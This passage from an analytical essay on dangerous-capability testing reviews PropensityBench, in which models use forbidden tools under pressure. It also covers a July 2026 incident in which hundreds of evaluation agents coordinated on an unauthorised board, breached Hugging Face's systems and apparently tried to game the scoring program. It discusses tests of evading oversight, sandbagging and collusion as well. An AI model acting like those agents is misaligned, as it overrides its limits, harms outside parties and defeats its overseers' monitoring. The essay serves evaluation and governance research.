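The second stage measures the commercial service as much as the model. Three Claude models returned no text in 68% to 79% of conversation turns, probably because a filter removed it, and the scoring rule counted an empty response as a successful refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.6 out of 100, but it would have scored 28.8 if conversations in which it returned no text at all had counted as zero. The model's own refusals could merit any score between those two, and the difference would matter to a customer who gets access without the filter. Jin and colleagues include resistance to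 misuse in their definition of dangerous capability, so by their definition a better filter makes a model less capable, whereas on Harding and Sharadin's account the filter only hides what the model can do.

For the third stage, another language model judged how usable the answers were. Its scores averaged 18.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those of three human experts who marked 50 of the same answers. The researchers therefore use its scores to rank models and make no claim about absolute risk, so a developer can't use the framework to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The framework also excludes nuclear and radiological threats and long autonomous tasks. Its trial in cybersecurity covered only three older models, all of which scored above 98% on the knowledge questions.

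*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does include self-replication and evading detection. It covers 30 categories of dangerous capability across cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. It has 979 scenarios, each run under six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, for a total of 5,874 tasks. About a fifth of the scenarios concern self-proliferation, including 26 on replication and 25 on unwanted coordination between AI systems.

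In each task, the model works as an agent and can finish its job with a safe tool or a forbidden one. The instructions explain the harm that the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool then fails every time, while increasingly senior people send messages urging the model to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79% of cases under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 15.8%, but in 59.3% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warning about its effects was the same.

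These results about propensity are useful, but they don't fill the gap in capability tests. The forbidden tools are simulations that need no input, so a model can "replicate itself" by calling a function with the right name. A model with no ability to copy itself could get the worst score. The benchmark may also overstate propensity in ordinary work, where the safe method usually succeeds. Sehwag and colleagues tested models under pressure because well-trained models rarely pick a harmful option without it.

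### The entries and their best public tests

The table below gives the public test that seems to come closest to measuring each listed capability. A test is public if someone has published its method and results, even if the questions are secret. The choices are judgements, and another auditor might prefer a different test for several rows.

| Entry | Closest public test | Format | Main weakness |
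|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Novices work with and without AI models | Few people finished, and the models date from mid-2025 |
| Chemical weapons | Chemistry part of WMDP, used by Meta | Multiple-choice questions | Covers written knowledge only, and models may have seen the answers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No widely used test | None | Realistic questions may require classified information |
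| Offensive hacking | Irregular's challenges | Agent tasks on real, current software | Success on some systems may not carry over to better-defended ones |
| Manipulation | Experiments by UK AISI and Oxford | AI systems compete with skilled human persuaders | A donation is a small step compared with a severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic's set of research tasks | Agent tasks scored against human work | The best models pass nearly all of them |
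| Long autonomous work | METR's time horizon | Software tasks of different lengths | Few tasks are long enough for the newest models |
| Self-replication | RepliBench | Agent tasks for separate abilities | A model that manages the parts may fail at the whole |
| Evading oversight | OpenAI's test of hidden underperformance | Testers tell a model to do badly and see whether monitoring notices | The result depends on the monitoring |
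| Collusion between AI systems | Coordination scenarios by Sehwag and colleagues | Choice between simulated tools | Shows willingness, with no evidence of ability |

Almost every listed capability has some test, so the gaps are narrower than they appear from the zeros in the six general benchmarks. But only a few of these tests resemble the threshold they are meant to help assess. Hacking has the best coverage, because testers can use real software and a computer can check the result. Apart from nuclear weapons, the capabilities with the weakest coverage involve oversight and collusion, where the available tests depend on one company's monitoring or on simulated tools.

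### Why the gaps persist

Secrecy explains most of the gap for nuclear weapons. Officials with clearance might test a model but be unable to publish the questions or the result, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the result was reassuring or no test had been run. Biology has a milder form of this problem because much of the science is public, though the most relevant test questions are not.

Trials with people require many participants and a lot of time, even when nothing is secret. About 6% of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the central tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, instead of 77. At the same number of hours per person, the trial would take about 100,000 hours of laboratory time. By the time anyone had analysed the results, the developer would probably have released several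 newer models. Tests of single steps take less time, but those steps may not be the ones that stop people.

Manipulation and political strategy cause harm across a society and over a long time, but an experiment usually measures how one conversation affects one person. The effect of a million such conversations on an election would depend on what opponents say, what newspapers report and whether people discuss the conversations with each other, and the experiment includes none of these. A realistic test would require trying to manipulate a real population, which no responsible researcher would do. Researchers could use simulated voters instead, but they would first have to show that simulated voters respond as people do.

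Other gaps exist because test builders prefer tasks that are easy to score. A multiple-choice question takes seconds to mark and gives the same result every time. This is probably one reason why 92% of the knowledge questions that Jin and colleagues used are general science, which they could take from existing question sets. Evading oversight is much harder to score. If a model succeeds, the monitor detects nothing wrong, so the tester needs an independent record of what the model did. The tester must also repeat the work when monitors improve. Useful AI research is hard to score because experts may disagree for months about whether a result matters.

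### When publishing a test would be dangerous

Some gaps in the public record are deliberate. A good question about a biological weapon asks for the step that attackers find hardest, and its answer key contains that step. Jin and colleagues release their code but keep their questions, scenarios and the models' answers under controlled access, partly because the material is hazardous. (They also cite the providers' terms, which forbid passing on raw outputs.)

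Publishing a test can be dangerous even without its answer key. If the test includes a program that automatically scores attempts at self-replication, someone could use those scores as rewards to train a model to get better at it. Published results can also help an attacker choose a model by showing which commercial services don't resist misuse.

Secrecy also has a scientific advantage, because a model is less likely to have seen private questions in training. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and a developer could replace a test that produced an awkward result without anyone noticing. Giving vetted researchers controlled access deals with part of this problem. Meta's use of low-risk organisms deals with another part, because a leak would do less damage, but someone then has to show that skill with the substitute carries over to the dangerous organism.

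The case for keeping tests secret is strongest for the later stages of making biological and chemical weapons, where a single correct answer could help someone make one. It is weaker for hacking challenges based on flaws that companies have already fixed. Sehwag and colleagues could publish their whole benchmark, including scenarios on weapons, because the dangerous tools in it do nothing. The argument hardly applies to automated AI research, since the test tasks resemble work that thousands of engineers already do in the open. Good tests are scarce in that area more because models quickly outgrow them and real research takes a long time to judge than because of secrecy.

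## How test results and incidents change the lists

A test result normally changes what a developer believes about one model without changing the list of dangerous capabilities. But since 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added, split, merged and dropped categories on their lists, and have changed the number of levels within categories.

| Change | Case | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|
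| Adding a category | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | The company's research on how AI manipulates people |
| Splitting a category | OpenAI divides "model autonomy" into three, April 2025 | A new threat model, and differences between the tests |
| Merging categories | OpenAI's second list puts nuclear and radiological threats back with biological and chemical ones, May 2026 | Regulation: the EU Code treats them as one risk |
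| Adding a level | Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels, April 2026 | A wish for earlier warning |
| Removing levels | OpenAI drops "low" and "medium", April 2025 | Disuse |
| Dropping a category | OpenAI removes persuasion, April 2025 | Policy on which harms the framework covers |

Neither company attributed any of these changes to a particular test score. This isn't surprising, because testers build each test for an existing category. A high score moves a model up the scale for that category but is little evidence of whether the list needs a different category.

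Scores could still justify some revisions. If models that do well on one half of a category often do badly on the other half, the developer has a reason to split it. The uneven scores of Reflection AI's Beam are weak evidence for splitting "biology". If the scores in two categories always rise together, the developer could merge them and run one fewer set of tests, though it would need both sets of scores to know this. OpenAI uses biological tests in place of chemical ones, but its reason is severity, which doesn't show that the two abilities rise together.

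Regulation may also have influenced Google DeepMind to add a threshold for manipulation. The EU Code, which lists manipulation as a risk, came out two months before the company added the threshold, although Flynn and colleagues don't mention the Code.

A developer can also keep an entry on its list but change the danger it covers. Google DeepMind originally treated its threshold for models that speed up AI research mainly as a misuse risk. In September 2025 it added protocols for the possibility that such a model might act without direction, since the company would probably be using the model in its own development work. It also extended its safety reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of these models, because under the new threat model the harm could begin before any customer had access.

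### How OpenAI split "model autonomy"

"Model autonomy" was one of the four categories OpenAI tracked in 2023. In April 2025 the company replaced it with AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research), long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction), and autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving and spreading).

OpenAI gave two reasons for separating self-improvement from the rest. First, it considered a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities a distinct danger that is new, hard to track and possibly irreversible. Second, it said the evaluations are different. A tester can measure self-improvement with research problems, or by observing how much faster the company's own research goes. Neither method shows whether a model could keep a server running under a false name or talk an employee into handing over a password during a long attack.

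A single category makes such results hard to report. Suppose a model is an excellent research engineer but fails when it has to rent a server, pay for it and stay hidden. A developer that goes by the best result will call the model highly autonomous and exaggerate the danger that it could spread, while one that averages the results will hide the fact that research is speeding up.

Splitting the category also let OpenAI match safeguards to each danger. At the High threshold for self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls, which protect the model from theft and tampering. A model that could replicate itself would presumably need other safeguards, such as strict limits on its access to networks and money.

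The other two parts of the old category, long-range autonomy and replication, lost their thresholds. OpenAI judged that the threat models for both were not yet mature enough for a tracked category, so it made them research categories that "could qualify in the future". It published no scores showing that models were good at one kind of autonomy and bad at another, so the split came mainly from reasoning about harms, with the difference in tests as a supporting argument. That is a reasonable basis, but it meant nobody had to measure long autonomous work before each release, even though an agent would probably need that ability to carry out an attack or speed up research.

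### Why Google DeepMind added a lower level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind sharpened the definitions of its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance. Such narrow definitions make the levels more meaningful, but a model can then improve a great deal without reaching any of them.

On 17 April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some of its domains to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", according to the updated announcement by Flynn and colleagues. These risks may deserve attention in their own right and may also be early signs of severe ones.

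The amount of warning depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a company sets its critical level at attacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and its lower level at 10 hours. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every four months, the company gets eight months' warning. But if a new model can complete attacks four times as long as the last model could, it could pass both levels at once, without warning.

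A year earlier, OpenAI had done the opposite, removing its "low" and "medium" levels because its staff didn't use them when carrying out the framework. The two decisions are compatible because a lower level is useful only if someone acts when a model reaches it. Flynn and colleagues don't specify what a company must do when a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, beyond evaluating the risk. If reaching one leads to more frequent testing, that would partly address Mowshowitz's worry about a series of modest improvements.

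### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated. From 11 to 13 July some of them attacked and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

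METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was less important to them. This motive is an inference, so it deserves less confidence than the number of messages, which is a matter of record.

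The incident combined four things that developers usually consider separately: skill at hacking, long work without supervision, coordination between agents, and an attempt to game a test. OpenAI's list sets thresholds for hacking but not for long autonomous work. It has no separate entry for coordination between agents working on the same task, although "undermining safeguards" includes collusion with the models that oversee a system. It also has no clear place for gaming a test. OpenAI's definition of sandbagging covers any response to an evaluation that differs significantly from how the model performs in real conditions. That could include an inflated score, but both remedies OpenAI suggests are for scores that are too low.

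OpenAI had foreseen part of this in 2025, when it warned that hacking skill combined with long-range autonomy could defeat its monitoring. But there is no test or threshold for that combination. The rules on when safeguards must be in place were also a poor fit. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. It requires safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level. Evaluations are part of development, so whether safeguards were required during them depended largely on whether staff recognised how capable the model was.

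According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The incident is therefore evidence of a measurement error as well as a gap in the list. Adding a "coordinated hacking" category would not have helped much if OpenAI had also underestimated the model's ability in that category.

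Developers underestimate such risks, perhaps partly because they test agents one at a time. If one agent in a thousand would start an unauthorised attack during a run (an invented figure), a tester who watches 50 agents one at a time has about a 5% chance of seeing an attack. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. This assumes that the agents act independently. If they can message each other, one agent's idea can spread to hundreds of others, making behaviour that is rare in a single agent common in the group.

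Shevlane and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the riskiest situations would involve several capabilities together, but testing every combination is impractical. OpenAI's three tracked and five research categories form 28 pairs, 56 groups of three and 70 groups of four. A developer can more practically start from a situation, such as many agents working unattended on a hard task with a flawed barrier around them, and test the capabilities it combines. The test's design then includes the number of agents and their ability to communicate. The EU Code classes these as affordances, which a list of capabilities alone leaves out.

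### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that its new safety measures were not solely a response to the breach. Constantin attributes the rewrite to the breach and to the finding that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more mildly, saying that OpenAI wants to "evolve" the framework. On any of these accounts, this is the clearest case so far of test results and an incident leading a developer to reopen its list.

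No new version seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The 2025 framework therefore seems to remain in force. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before it did.

OpenAI has changed its practices much faster than its list. Its new monitoring system uses classifiers to check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reported that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed, which suggests that OpenAI took the incident seriously.

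OpenAI has also changed who is responsible for the framework. At the end of July, it broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cited the Financial Times in reporting that other teams took over the work on biological and cyber risks. Specialists in each field may now be closer to the engineers who build the models, but an incident that crosses several fields could more easily be missed when no single team is responsible for the whole list.

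### Searching for capabilities nobody has listed

OpenAI found out about its agents' coordination because the agents attacked another company. Developers would rather find such things by deliberately searching for them, but there is a great deal to search for. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that an AI system will soon do it too. Many of the resulting risks can't be observed yet. On this view, most human skills, and whatever harm each could cause, are candidates for a list.

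Open-ended testing is the most direct method. Testers give a model varied tasks and tools, with no fixed set of questions, and look for anything surprising. They then have to judge whether a surprising ability could lead to serious harm, which usually requires a different kind of expert. The July evaluation was an accidental test of this type, because OpenAI set out to measure hacking and learned how hundreds of agents organise themselves.

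OpenAI has since let outsiders look more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI hopes their access will help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it. The assignments are narrower than this suggests:

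- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training.

All four assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI can oversee them. The work may well reveal an unlisted capability, but none of the organisations appears to have been asked to look for one. Transluce comes closest because it is searching for missing tests.

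Monitoring the use of released models can reveal abilities that no tester thought of, because millions of people try things for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes how the teams that monitor use and enforce policies share what they learn with the safety teams that work on models before release. Monitoring works best for harms that are small and frequent at first. OpenAI acknowledges that experience with earlier releases provides important information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for safeguards before it has ever happened.

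An incident report from one company can prompt another to search for similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reported. Without such disclosures, each company may treat its own incident as a one-off fault in a sandbox. A larger collection of reports might show which abilities recur in incidents but are not on any list. ITPro describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. The allegation is unproven, but reports of even a fraction of that many incidents would be useful to whoever rewrites the framework.

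The EU Code requires developers that sign it to search for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. This duty is valuable mainly because it prevents developers from treating those four as a complete list. But a developer that searches by going through the Code's longer list item by item can still miss whatever its drafters missed.

There doesn't seem to be any published study of how well these searches work. Nobody can therefore say what share of a model's unlisted dangerous abilities a typical search would find. Researchers could estimate this by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same model without communicating. If they find n₁ and n₂ worrying abilities, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

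N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 12 abilities, the other finds 10, and four appear in both sets. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 18 different abilities between them, so about 12 remain to be found. The method assumes that every ability is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. In practice, both teams would tend to find the obvious ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would still be more informative than a statement that experts looked and found nothing new.

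### Thresholds based on general ability

If developers can't be sure of finding every dangerous capability, they could base safeguards on a model's general ability, whatever its particular strengths. The idea is older than most capability lists. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and raised the possibility of limiting how fast capabilities grow each year. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2023 framework, suggested adding a category or two for raw capability, intelligence and economic value. It warned that people would feel pressure to hand over decisions to a very capable system, a danger that no test of hacking or biology would detect.

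OpenAI returned to the idea on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. It also proposed that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI believes perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", is the most promising basis for these thresholds. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

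Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the tokens before it)

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

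OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki makes the technical case, gives figures for several of the company's models. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probabilities in the table are e^−L, a kind of average of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
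| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that most surprising new capabilities come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, and that later training and prompting mostly draw them out. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, while researchers have used perplexity since before GPT-2. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a general threshold, because such a threshold would apply even to a dangerous capability that was not on the list and had no test. He also thinks AI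 could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would leave little time to revise the lists.

The same admission supports the main objection. A developer that learns its model has reached 0.70 can't tell from that score whether it should block questions about viruses, warn the operators of power grids or prepare for political manipulation. There is also no obvious place to put the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and adds that perplexity misses at least half of what makes models capable. He reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress in that time came from later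 training and from models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have let through years of increasingly dangerous models. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could also shift its effort to later training.

Comparing companies would be difficult too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different laboratories' scores not directly comparable. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 200. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the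 total by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies would still be testing on different texts. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted.

The scale is also uneven. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest value it can reach. If that floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while the same improvement from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two-fifths. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger increases in intelligence, so equal steps on the scale would become more dangerous over time.

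Some of the objections matter less if perplexity replaces another general measure instead of a list. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for pacing development but prefers it to computing power, since much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. The proposal is incomplete for now. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

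Measures of general capability seem best suited to deciding when a developer should examine a model more closely and when it should take precautions that work against many harms, such as monitoring and isolation. OpenAI already uses them this way when it monitors every model at or above Sol's level, as does Google DeepMind with its general benchmarks. Choosing a biology filter, or deciding who may use a model's hacking skills, still requires a test of the particular capability. Even OpenAI's first general threshold would require a test of whether the model can evade oversight, because a developer would have to show that it could monitor the model. Such tests are still weak.
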